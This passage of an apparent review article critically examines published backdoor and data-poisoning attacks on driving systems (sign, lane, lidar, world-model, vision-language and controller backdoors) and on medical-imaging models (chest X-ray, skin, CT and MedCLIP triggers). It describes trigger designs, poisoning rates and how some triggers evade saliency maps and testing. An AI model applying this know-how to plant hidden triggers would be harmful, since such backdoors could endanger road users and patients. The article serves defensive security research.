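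The team also tried paper decals that looked similar but reflected lidar pulses differently, and the boxes still shrank by 46% to 51%. The backdoor may respond weakly to anything in that part of the window, in which case ordinary family cars would set it off. Or the networks may draw boxes that are too small for the cars in these recordings even without a trigger. When the team rebuilt two earlier lidar attacks with the same decal, the boxes shrank by 34% to 50%, much as they did with the paper decals, which fits the second explanation. A clean network's results on the same recordings would show which explanation is right, but the main comparisons don't include them.

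The attack on the combined network worked even though Chaturvedi and colleagues altered only the lidar half of its training data. A camera gives little protection if a single network learns from both sensors and the labels are wrong. A separate camera network with its own clean training data could still detect the car.

### Success on images and outdoors

| Study | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Success on altered images | Outdoor trials | Success outdoors | False activations |
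|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FIGhost* | Lamp-lit marks on signs | Attacker controls all training | No separate score | 104 photographs at 5 m | 94–100% | No rate for ordinary graffiti |
| Wu and colleagues | Lamp-lit marks on signs | 5% | About 97% | 1–4 m, up to 25° to either side, day and night | Day: 90–100% at 1–2 m; night: 50–100% at 4 m | Correct readings in one video while the marks were unlit |
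| Xu and colleagues | Laser spot on signs | 5% | No separate score | 676 cropped photographs, 5–30 m | Below 40% at first; 91–95% after adjustment on the same photographs | 5% or less for a spot of the wrong colour |
| Han and colleagues | Two cones | 0.6–2.8% | About 96% claimed; average errors of 19–26° | Two vehicles, a car park and a road | No rate; one vehicle hit trees | No rate for ordinary cones |
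| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Mud or cones | 10% | 74% or 92%, with mud | 100 photographs at four sites, day and night | 57%, with cones | No rate for ordinary cones |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Decal on a car window | A small share | No separate score | About 500 recordings | Boxes 90–96% smaller | Boxes 46–51% smaller with paper decals |

Backdoors learned from edited images can respond to real objects. The table is little help in predicting how often they will, because only two of the studies give percentages for both edited images and real objects, and neither pair is a direct comparison. The two lamp-lit marks also show how much the choice of test conditions can change the result. If Wu and colleagues had tested only up to 2 metres, they would have reported that the attack works by day at every distance.

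All the networks were research models that the teams had trained or fine-tuned themselves, and none of the teams attacked the software in a production car. The two teams that name the camera they used to photograph signs both used a phone, which may handle glare and darkness differently from a car's camera. None of the tests involved traffic lights. Most of the teams report that some common defences failed to stop their attacks.

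### Braking distance and sustained errors

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 4 metres before a sign in 0.3 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs about 14 metres to stop. At 80 km/h it needs about 35 metres. To stop in time, a car must therefore read a stop sign from well beyond most of the distances in these tests.

*FIGhost* found that the attack success rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The team argues that this hardly reduces the threat, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. That may hold in slow city traffic, but on a faster road the car would have read the stop sign correctly and begun to brake before the marks had any effect. The backdoor would then have to override the decision to brake, and planning software that stores earlier readings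 might ignore the new one.

Many of the tests also aimed for the less dangerous error, making a car stop or yield unnecessarily. The laser attack made other signs look like "stop and yield", and two of the three goals in *FIGhost* produced a stop sign that wasn't there. Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, but hiding a real stop sign could send a car into crossing traffic. The tests of hidden signs had success rates of 94% to 100% at 5 metres.

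The outdoor percentages don't measure how long an error lasts as a car approaches, which was also unknown for the traffic lights in *Bait and Switch*. Wu and colleagues filmed one sign for a minute, and the classifier misread it only when the lamp was on. However, the camera was not on a car approaching at speed.

Only Han and colleagues report what a vehicle did. They tested a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, both running off-the-shelf driving software, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one test the unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, steered left and hit trees at the roadside. The error therefore lasted long enough to pass through the steering software and move the vehicle off its path, which tests on photographs cannot show. But the team gives only examples from the road tests, with no count of runs, so readers can't tell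 whether the crash was typical or the one success among many attempts.

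## Driving models that predict and plan: experiments with poisoned data

In Han and colleagues' road test, a lane detector passed a wrong line to the steering software, and the vehicle hit trees. Newer driving systems pass on more detailed information than a lane line or a sign's label. A vision-language model generates text answers to questions about the camera images. A video world model predicts what the camera will record over the next few moments, and a planner uses that prediction to choose a path. Some networks output steering and throttle commands directly. Whatever the design, a controller finally turns the plan into movements of the wheels and brakes. Researchers have planted backdoors at each of these stages.

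A system with a world model has two parts:

(H, X̂) = F(X)

A = G(H, c)

Here X is the recent camera frames, F is the world model and X̂ is the video it predicts. H is the set of internal numbers that describe the expected future. The planner G combines H with a route instruction c and outputs A, a series of positions for the car to pass through. H is the planner's only source of information about the road.

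If an attacker trains F to produce nearly the same H for a road with a cyclist on it as for an empty road, the planner G will plan a path for an empty road. This can happen even if every path in G's training data is correct and G has learned from them perfectly, so an audit of only that data would find nothing wrong. Ding and colleagues exploited the same weakness by poisoning a rain filter so that it passed a false image to the next piece of software.

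### A rider who vanishes from the prediction

*BadDreamer* tests this idea on VaViM, an open-source world model, and VaVAM, the planner built on top of it. The attacker can alter only the data used to fine-tune the world model, not the planner's labels or the car's software. Each training example is an eight-frame clip from a front camera, and the model learns to predict the last four frames from the first four. To poison a clip, the team edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so those still show a clear road.

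VaViM converts each frame into a sequence of codes q and learns to predict each code from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training minimises

−Σ log P(qᵢ | q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁)

over the codes of the future frames. On a poisoned clip, the model lowers this loss by predicting that the rider disappears. The attack resembles clean-label poisoning because the target is genuine footage, but the pairing is false, since riders don't vanish between one frame and the next. A reviewer who looked only at the target frames would approve them. Playing all eight frames in order would expose the edit.

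The team fine-tuned VaViM on 28,130 clips, then froze it and trained the planner on clean driving paths. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests. In 90.3%, the planner continued when it should have slowed, yielded or stopped. Both errors occurred in 86.2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Object in the input frames | Rider or object missing from prediction | Unsafe "go" | Both |
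|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider in all four | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider in all four | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider in all four | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider, sometimes in only part of the clip | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned | Blue-clothed rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

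The test was open-loop, meaning that no car followed the planned paths. The team did not measure closed-loop collisions, although one figure caption describes the straight path as ending in a collision. A moving car would make a new prediction moments later, with the rider nearer and larger in the picture, but this might not help much because the backdoor worked best when the rider was in every input frame.

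An ordinary world model (the clean row) also loses the rider in nearly a fifth of the tests, so the poisoning accounts only for the rise above that, about 74 percentage points in both missing riders and combined failures. The number of tests is unclear. An appendix lists 28 attack clips for the 5% setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%. Most of the percentages for fully visible riders would fit a set of 80 clips, which is small but large enough to rule out chance as the cause of a gap this wide.

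The definition of an unsafe action is more doubtful. The team counted a plan as "go" if it ended at least 1.0 (presumably metres) ahead of the car. It's unclear how that rule classifies a swerve, the safe response in the team's own example. The recorded drivers never met the rider, so someone had to judge what the right action would have been or set a rule for it.

If the planner goes on because the rider is missing from the prediction, the table should show it going on less often when the rider is still there. The clean system behaved as expected, going on in about two-thirds of the tests where the rider was missing and in 6% of the others. But with 2.5% poisoning, at least one predicted frame still contained the rider in 13.8% of the tests, and the planner went on in all of them. The rider may have vanished after the first frame or two, which the strict definition doesn't count. Or the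 poisoning may have corrupted H, which the planner uses instead of the finished picture, even where the picture still contained a rider. In that case, engineers who watched the predicted video for missing riders would overlook some of the failures.

The look-alike tests weaken the claim that the backdoor stays hidden. The poisoned system made both errors for 24.6% of riders in blue, about twice the clean system's rate for riders in yellow, although the team concludes that the backdoor depends on the specific yellow rider. A developer who tested the poisoned system with ordinary cyclists would have a good chance of noticing a problem, even without guessing the cause.

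The experiment covers one system, one camera and one kind of trigger. The team calls the rider a physical trigger, but it exists only as an edit to recorded video.

### Backdoors in a model's answers

A poisoned vision-language model can describe the road falsely. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two sizes of a model that answers questions about scenes recorded by six cameras. They used an image generator to add graffiti to a wall in the scene, and trained the model to include the attacker's text in its answer when both the graffiti and a question in Chinese instead of English were present.

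Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded on 86.67% of triggered questions with the smaller model and 90.00% with the larger. At 2.5%, it succeeded on 75% with each model. Questions without the trigger set off the attack in 0.19% of cases on the smaller model and never on the larger.

The graffiti contributed very little. With only the change of language as the trigger, the attack succeeded on average 85% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger, so adding graffiti made it slightly less successful on the larger model. Graffiti alone succeeded 30% and 12% of the time, respectively. Every individual success rate is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 triggered questions per test. If so, the difference between 85% and 86.67% is one answer in 60.

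Wang and colleagues say the backdoor activates only when both parts of the trigger, graffiti and a question in Chinese, are present. The published results don't include a test in which the model trained on both parts is asked a question in Chinese about a street without graffiti. This matters on the road because someone spraying graffiti can't control the language of the car's questions. If those questions were always in Chinese, half of the trigger would always be present.

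Under the threat model, the attacker controls only the fine-tuning data. However, the method also specifies which weights to adapt and how heavily to weight the poisoned examples, which a data supplier would not normally decide. The test was open-loop and evaluated only the text answers, so it included no driving decisions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to delay the model's answers rather than make them wrong. They overlaid faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses on front-camera images and added a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer. One version of the passage began with a funny story, and another with a notice that the model needed an update. This attacker also needs access only to the training data, but has to edit both the images and the answers.

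The success rate here is the share of triggered images that produced the long opening. With 10% of the images poisoned, it ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. For a bicycle reflection in the larger model, it rose from 3% with 5% poisoned to 71% with 20% poisoned. The results for the two passages are identical at 5%, 15% and 20% but differ at 10%, so the passages were probably not tested separately at every rate.

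Liu and colleagues inferred the delay from word counts and did not time a vehicle's response. In their example, the average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. At 50 words a second, the extra text would take about one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. But the normal answer would already take three and a half seconds to generate. A car that waited for it before braking would be dangerous even without a backdoor, so a sensible design would leave urgent decisions to a faster system. Limiting the length of answers would only partly solve the problem, because the useless text comes first and the limit might cut off the answer itself.

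The backdoor also responded to reflections it had not been trained on. Bicycle reflections could trigger a backdoor trained on motorbike reflections, and vice versa. A model poisoned through the front camera gave long answers in 37% of tests with the reflection in the rear camera, compared with 43% with it in the front. This makes the attack easier to trigger but also easier to discover, because windscreens and wet roads often produce reflections. The main results do not include a rate of false activation for natural reflections.

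### Other cars as the trigger

Both language-model experiments produced text that no vehicle acted on. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* reports closed-loop tests in which a poisoned driving program steered a simulated car. The program was trained by offline reinforcement learning, which means it learned from records of earlier drives to choose actions that lead to a high total reward. Each record included the actions taken and a numerical reward for how well things went.

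The trigger was a particular movement by two nearby vehicles, such as passing the car on both sides at once. In 10% of the training data, the team paired such a movement with a sudden left turn and changed the reward to reinforce the turn. They then let the program drive 100 times under each condition and counted how often it failed to reach its destination.

| Map | Clean program | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, two cars pass at once | Poisoned, one passes and one overtakes | Poisoned, one brakes and one overtakes |
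|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 100% | 89% | 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The trigger has a large effect on driving, and the effect depends on how the program learns. One version only imitated the recorded actions. On the hard map, the trigger made this version stray about twelve times as far from a clean program's path, but it failed no more often, in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without.

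At first the program also turned left when only one car passed. The team reduced these errors by adding an equal number of near misses, which are similar movements paired with correct driving. The failure rate in near-miss traffic fell from 78–100% to 0–13%. The attacker therefore has to supply about twice as much data as the 10% figure suggests.

In principle the attacker needs access only to the data, and the team imagines a dishonest annotation company in that role. But such companies usually label objects in images. The car logs its own steering and the developer normally calculates the reward, so an outside annotator might be unable to change either. The simulated program also received a list of 259 numbers, including distances to nearby objects, instead of camera images. A real car would first have to detect and track both vehicles correctly.

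To measure how often the trigger occurs in normal traffic, the team searched recordings of US roads from 2005 and 2006. They estimated that two cars passed together in 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770. The team regards this as uncommon, but a test car that other vehicles passed 100 times a day would meet the trigger about once every eight days, and a fleet would meet it daily. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go undetected through months of road testing would need a rarer movement as the trigger.

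### A controller that overreacts to one rhythm

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, attacked the last stage of the chain, where there may be no neural network at all. One of the two controllers they poisoned, known as PID, computes its command u from the error e, such as the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead:

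u = Kp·e + Ki·(sum of past errors) + Kd·(rate of change of e)

Engineers often choose the three numbers Kp, Ki and Kd from recorded drives. The attack works through resonance, because three numbers can't store a separate rule for a trigger in the way Manoj and Blum describe for larger models. Every control system amplifies some rhythms more than others, as a playground swing does, and the attacker alters the recorded data so that the tuned controller strongly amplifies one chosen rhythm. The attacker needs access to the data, knowledge of the tuning method and a model of how the vehicle moves.

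The team ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, the simulator that Patel and colleagues used for their billboard tests. The attacker drives the first of three cars in a line, speeding up and slowing down in the chosen rhythm. The middle car, which has ordinary cruise control, copies these speed changes. The third car, which has the poisoned controller, overreacts and runs into the middle car, while the attacker drives away in an undamaged car.

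When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the poisoned car crashed in 33% of tests with the PID controller and 78% with the LQR controller. The often-quoted 100% crash rate applies only to acceleration from 3.5 to 5 m/s². Cars with clean controllers never crashed.

Other drivers would notice this manoeuvre. In the team's worked example, the attacker's acceleration peaks at 2.5 m/s² and varies at 0.55 radians per second, or one cycle every 11 seconds. If the acceleration follows a smooth wave, the attacker's speed swings by about 33 km/h within each cycle. With a peak of 5 m/s², it would swing by about 65 km/h. A cautious human in the middle car would probably drop back instead of copying the attacker.

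In a second test, the attacker placed patches on the road at regular intervals to disturb the lane-keeping system. The team reports a result of 62%, which is the share of the car's width that crossed the lane line (about 1.3 metres), not a success rate. The team had chosen the weakest disturbance that would make the clean car touch the line, so that car scored 0% by design.

Burbano and colleagues also tried the cruise-control attack on small robots moving at 1 metre per second. The poisoned robot crashed in half of the trials when the lead robot varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, and in all of them at 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. With a clean controller, it never crashed. These collisions were between physical machines, but laboratory robots differ greatly from cars on a motorway.

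### Why good scores don't rule out a backdoor

A developer comparing the two versions of VaViM on ordinary clips might have chosen the poisoned one. In the *BadDreamer* experiment, the model with 5% poisoning scored 22.8 on a measure of how far predicted frames depart from real ones, where lower is better, and the clean model scored 29.5. The poisoned model's planner also had a slightly smaller average error. The measure of frame quality wouldn't necessarily penalise the attack even with the rider in view, because an empty road is also a realistic picture.

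The usual score for a planner measures the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. If a rider was edited into a clip, the human drove on because there was nobody to avoid. If such poisoned clips were in the test set, a plan that went straight through the rider would therefore score better than one that swerved.

Language scores have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues report that their backdoored models scored higher on clean questions by BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Scores on two other measures of overlap, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell slightly. None of these scores measures what the model does when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues' models usually reached the right answer after the irrelevant story, so a test that graded only the final answer could pass them even when the reflection was in view.

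Closed-loop testing, which assurance rules may require, catches more, but only if the test includes a situation that triggers the backdoor. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, 30 times on each poisoned controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the other. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to an immediate collision, whereas the attack first lets the gap grow and then closes it quickly. For a controller this simple, engineers can avoid the search by calculating how strongly it amplifies oscillations at every frequency, but nobody can do the same for every scene that a camera might record.

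## Medical images: experiments with planted triggers

In medical imaging, the effect of a backdoor depends on the model's task. In a classifier, it changes the diagnosis. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as kidney or tumour, so a backdoor can shrink a lesion's outline or remove it. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), classification is the most studied target, and the medical experiments also tend to target classifiers.

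### A few black pixels on a chest radiograph

Nwadike and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. They put a small black square on 40% of the training images and relabelled each of these as showing one chosen disease and none of the others. They then trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, four times from different random starting points.

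The table gives the highest value at any stage of training, averaged over the four networks. The looser test requires a probability of at least 0.6 for the chosen disease, and the stricter one 0.9.

| Black square | ASR, looser test | ASR, stricter test | AUROC on clean images | AUROC on triggered images, against the true diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 57.4% | 26.8% | 0.846 | 0.848 |
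| 1 pixel | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.851 | 0.704 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 100% | 99.7% | 0.850 | 0.727 |

The ASR is close to 100% for every square, and with the two larger squares the clean AUROC of 0.85 matches the control's. Compared with the control, however, the trigger adds only about 43 percentage points to the ASR on the looser test and 73 on the stricter one.

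The two smallest squares may be unreliable triggers. A working backdoor should lower the score in the last column, because it pushes the network away from the true diagnoses. With these squares the score peaked at 0.824, the same peak as for clean images, so at some stage of training the network was ranking the diseases as if the trigger weren't there. At another stage the attack succeeded every time. The attacker in this scenario can't decide when training stops, so the 100% for a single pixel is a best case. The 3 by 3 square was more dependable. Its lowest ASR during training was 99.4% on the looser test and 67.4% on the stricter one, and it also worked when the team placed it at random positions.

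A 40% poisoning rate is very high. If the whole collection went into training, the attacker would have to edit about 45,000 files, and at least 40% of the images would then have the same diagnosis. A developer who counted the diagnoses would almost certainly notice. Nwadike and colleagues report no lower rate, so their experiment is good evidence that a network can learn a tiny trigger but poor evidence that an attacker could plant one unnoticed. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis rather than an experiment, points out that 250 poisoned images would make up 2.5% of a specialised dataset of 10,000. The same number would make up 0.2% of the chest collection.

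### Heatmaps that move to the trigger

Nwadike's team also used saliency maps to try to expose the backdoor when someone uses it. These maps colour the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The team made them with Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly the score for a disease responds to activity in each region of one of the network's inner layers. On an ordinary radiograph, the map highlighted the centre of the lungs. When the team added the black square, the highlight moved to the breastbone, where the square was. A map taken from the middle of the network located the square more precisely, though it did so less clearly late in training.

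A radiologist who saw such a map might well question the prediction. However, the paper shows this for only one radiograph, at three stages of training, and doesn't count how often it happens. The team also acknowledges that it did not test a trigger in a place where a real sign of disease might appear. A highlight there would look reasonable. The map can help only when someone is viewing a triggered image, so a hospital couldn't use it to rule out a backdoor before buying a model.

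### Hiding the trigger in an image's frequencies

A saliency map can point to a square because the square has a location. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed a trigger that has none. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Broad waves carry gradual shading and narrow ones carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. The phases largely determine where the edges of things appear. For the broadest waves, FIBA mixes in the amplitudes of an unrelated photograph:

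new amplitude = (1 − α) × scan's amplitude + α × photograph's amplitude

Here α sets the strength of the mixture. The phases do not change, so the outlines in the scan stay in place and only the shading shifts slightly across the whole picture.

The classification test used 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in eight categories. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the network labelled 99.53% of triggered images as actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin. Its clean accuracy was 85.43%, against 86.15% without poisoning. The choice of target category made little difference to the ASR, which was 99.50% when the target was an ordinary mole. That backdoor is more worrying because it would make the network label a triggered image of a melanoma as a harmless mole. Feng and colleagues repeated the training on three different splits of the data and got almost the same results.

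The hidden trigger was no more effective than a plain white square, which reached 99.85%, but it was harder to detect. In the team's examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the square but produced a nearly normal map for the frequency trigger. A hospital that relied on saliency maps after reading the chest X-ray study would therefore miss this kind of attack.

At first, mixing in the wrong photograph set off the backdoor 83% of the time. The team reduced this to 7% by also training on images that contained traces of other photographs but kept their correct labels. The attacker therefore has to supply about as many of these decoys as poisoned images. Without them, ordinary differences in shading between two clinics' cameras might set off the backdoor, and staff would probably notice the errors. The study did not test whether real cameras have this effect.

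### When the outline changes instead of the label

Feng and colleagues tried the same triggers on two harder tasks. In CT scans from 210 kidney cases, they tried to make the model label tumour pixels as healthy kidney. In 2,147 frames of endoscopy video, they tried to make a detector report image flaws as surgical instruments. They poisoned 30% of the kidney data and 20% of the endoscopy data.

| Trigger | Skin images given the attacker's label | Tumour pixels labelled as kidney | Picture flaws reported as instruments |
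|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.85% | 58.99% | 10.53% |
| Faint overlay of another image | 99.92% | 67.60% | 16.32% |
| Slight warping | 99.35% | 21.66% | 10.57% |
| Frequency trigger | 99.53% | 71.44% | 16.63% |

All four triggers work in classification, but their success in segmentation varies widely. Feng and colleagues argue that this is because a square or a warp damages the pixels that a segmentation model has to label, while the frequency trigger leaves the image's layout intact.

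The 71% is a share of pixels, not patients, so it could mean that seven tumours in ten disappear or that every tumour shrinks. If a round tumour 4 centimetres across lost 71% of its area evenly, it would measure about 2.2 centimetres on the scan. That could mislead a doctor checking whether a treatment works, but a radiologist would still see the tumour. The paper doesn't separate these two outcomes, which call for different safeguards.

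It also lacks a baseline, because even an unpoisoned model labels some tumour pixels as kidney. The warping attack hardly changed the outlines. Their overlap with the true tumour, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, fell from 53% to 50%. Its success rate was still 22%, so perhaps as much as 20 points of every figure in that column is ordinary error. The frequency trigger reduced the overlap from 55% to 21%, which is far too much for ordinary error to explain.

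The endoscopy result is weaker, and the detector was poor at finding image flaws even on clean frames. The test involved no lesions, so it isn't evidence that a backdoor can hide disease from an endoscopist.

A segmentation model can also respond to a trigger without changing its outlines. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a response to let developers prove that someone has copied their model. For each pixel, the model calculates a probability that it belongs to the organ or lesion, and software draws the outline where the probability crosses a threshold. The trigger shifts these probabilities without pushing any across the threshold. With one widely used model, the trigger produced this hidden mark in over 95% of cases, while the accuracy of the outlines fell by less than 1%. The developer controls the whole training process, so the result doesn't show what a data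 supplier could do. But a hospital that compared only the outlines would find no sign of the backdoor. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) presents several harmful attacks on segmentation, but for general images rather than medical scans.

### A trigger in the scanner's measurements

All the triggers so far are edits to a finished picture. A CT scanner first records how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software then reconstructs a picture from those measurements. A square pasted into the measurements spreads into streaks and noise in the reconstructed picture.

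At the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical image computing, Yang, Chen and colleagues presented *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, which puts the trigger in the measurements from which a scan is reconstructed. They calculated a pattern to influence a classifier but hardly disturb the reconstruction, and trained the classifier to separate COVID-19 scans from normal ones. The ASR was 98.38%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.83% to 99.18%. The triggered images scored 0.979 for structural similarity to the clean ones, where 1 means identical. A pasted square achieved about the same ASR but scored only 0.618, and anyone would notice the damage. FIBA's method, adapted to this setting, had an ASR of 99.61% and a similarity of 0.958, so the new trigger's advantage over it is modest.

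The ASR depended heavily on the strength of the pattern. It was 2.70% at a tenth of the usual strength and 97.86% at three tenths. Because it rises so steeply, recalibrating the scanner or using a noisier one might affect whether the attack works, but Yang and colleagues tested neither.

The percentages probably overstate how well both the classifier and the attack work. The scans came from 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 without, all from one imaging centre. Yang's team split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and doesn't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. Neighbouring slices of one chest are nearly identical, so the classifier could score well by recognising patients instead of disease. The team also doesn't report the poisoning rate.

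Yang and colleagues argue that their attacker needs less access than earlier ones, because breaking into the scanner or its data connection is enough. But the pattern works only on a classifier trained with poisoned data, so someone would also need access to the training process. The team also used a trained classifier to calculate the pattern. The experiment used a public dataset and did not attack a real scanner.

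### Models that match images with text

Hospitals and companies increasingly start from a foundation model, a large general model that they adapt to their own task. MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest radiographs, learns to match images with written findings and classifies a new radiograph by choosing the sentence that fits it best. Few public radiographs come with their original reports, so the training pairs any image that carries a disease label with any text about that disease. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, point out that this is a weakness because one wrong label produces many wrong pairs.

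Researchers fine-tuned two versions of MedCLIP on radiographs with a trigger and a false label. On a COVID-19 test set, a trigger square covering 2% of the image had an attack success rate of 98% with both versions. On a pneumonia set, the same method had success rates of only 51% and 34%. These rose to 63% and 47% when the attacker also altered the model directly.

The square trigger may have had no effect on the pneumonia set. Jin and colleagues define success as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, and half of the images in this set showed pneumonia. If they counted every image, a model that ignored the square would still assign about half to the target class. Frequency triggers had success rates of 92% to 100% on the same set.

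A bigger problem is that the paper gives inconsistent figures for the amount of poisoned data. The abstract says 0.05%, the results section 0.5% and the conclusion 5%. The appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, which means 5% to 20%, and this fits the published training procedure. The square on the COVID-19 images needed 20% poisoned data, 400 times the figure in the abstract. The abstract's figure is probably the result of a misplaced decimal point, and if so, the study does not show that a handful of bad labels can corrupt a medical model.

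*BAPLe* (2024) describes an attack that needs far fewer images. It uses prompt learning, in which a developer leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts only a short string of numbers placed before each disease name. The attacker tunes this string together with a faint noise pattern that serves as the trigger. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate of over 90% for the original attack on several models and datasets. They also moved poisoned strings between four medical models, using six sets of chest radiographs and tissue slides. The backdoor sometimes survived, depending on the dataset and the source model. The attacker in this scenario is a company that tunes the string for a hospital, or a stranger who posts one online.

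### Poisoning by one hospital in joint training

Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied what a single dishonest hospital could do to an image generator that several hospitals train by federated learning. Researchers can use the generator's artificial scans when privacy rules prevent them from using real ones. The generator is trained to produce scans that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to tell real scans from artificial ones.

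The dishonest hospital runs the official training software correctly but puts triggers on its own images. Its discriminator learns to focus on the triggers, which disrupts the training of the discriminator and generator against each other. When the central server averages the hospitals' generators, the damage carries over to the shared generator, which then produces noisy scans. A diagnostic model trained with these scans performs worse than one trained with scans from an unpoisoned generator.

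Although Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack, it is closer to an attack on availability because no trigger later turns one diagnosis into another. The study shows that a hospital can damage a shared model through its data alone. It leaves open whether one hospital could plant a working trigger in a shared diagnostic model the same way.

The server has to judge each hospital by the numbers it sends. *ASMR* (2025), a study of faulty and malicious participants in joint training, notes that tumour tissue varies and that the variation grows when several institutions take part. An honest hospital with unusual patients might therefore look like an attacker.

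### Who could put a trigger on a patient's scan

To use a backdoor, someone has to put the trigger into a particular patient's image months or years after the poisoning. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes who might try this and what each of them could access.

Patients can alter images they supply themselves, such as a photograph of a mole sent to an online clinic. Chang's team suggests that patients might want a false negative to avoid stigma, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians choose which images the software receives and could profit from unnecessary treatment. Insurers may have the most money at stake but little access, so they would need an accomplice. Criminals could break into a hospital's image archive, often through outdated operating systems. A company that runs the software for the hospital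 might also control the training data and the model.

Most of these people couldn't both poison the training data and add the trigger to a scan. A patient has no access to the training data, and a labelling contractor never handles the patient's scan. Anyone who can edit scans in the archive also has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' files. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who wants the software to misread an image that still looks right to a human reader. It is therefore most dangerous where the software acts first or alone, such as when it sorts the reading list or checks an insurance claim.

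A patient might be able to wear a trigger, since objects that block X-rays are already common in medical images. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) trained a detector for several types of artefact and found at least one in 22% of about 398,000 mammograms. Nearly all the images with marks from spot compression, in which staff press on a small area to examine it more closely, came from women whose screening result was not normal. A model could learn to link those marks to abnormal results without any attacker. As with ordinary traffic cones, a common object would make a poor trigger because it would reveal the backdoor. All the experiments with planted triggers described here altered digital data rather than placing an object on a patient.

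### What conversion and resizing do to a trigger

An image goes through several conversions between the scanner and the network. Scanners store images in DICOM, a standard format whose header records the settings used. Researchers selected 93 header fields from four manufacturers for a UK study of breast imaging, *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025). These fields identify the machine or describe settings that may affect how the image looks. A trigger added at the detector passes through all this processing, but one added to an exported file skips it. If the conversions in the clinic differ from those used in training, the trigger may reach the network as a pattern it has never learned.

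Shrinking an image weakens small triggers the most. If software averages a radiograph from 2,000 pixels wide down to 224, about 80 original pixels merge into each new one, so a single black pixel darkens the new pixel by at most 1/80 of the full range. A black square would have to be about 27 pixels wide in the original to measure 3 by 3 pixels when it reaches the network, and a radiologist might spot it at that size. The frequency trigger should survive shrinking better, since averaging removes fine detail and keeps gradual shading. Shrinking can also help an attacker. In Han and colleagues' lane images, the trigger appeared only at the smaller size.

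The few direct tests gave mixed results, so a hospital can't count on its routine image conversions to remove a backdoor. *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, planted patch, warp and frequency triggers in chest X-ray models. Shrinking each image and padding the edges stopped only some of the attacks. Khan and colleagues tested blurring, JPEG compression and other changes against their noise trigger. The benefit varied strongly with the model and the dataset, and accuracy on clean images sometimes fell.

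No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested planted triggers at full clinical resolution. Feng and colleagues shrank their skin images to 224 by 224 pixels, and Yang and colleagues used CT images of 256 by 256. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, from 2026, used chest radiographs of only 28 by 28. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels covers about 1% of an image that small but would cover about 0.0002% of a radiograph of 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, so a network given the full radiograph might never learn the trigger.

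## Incorrect lesion labels: experiments and audits of clinical datasets

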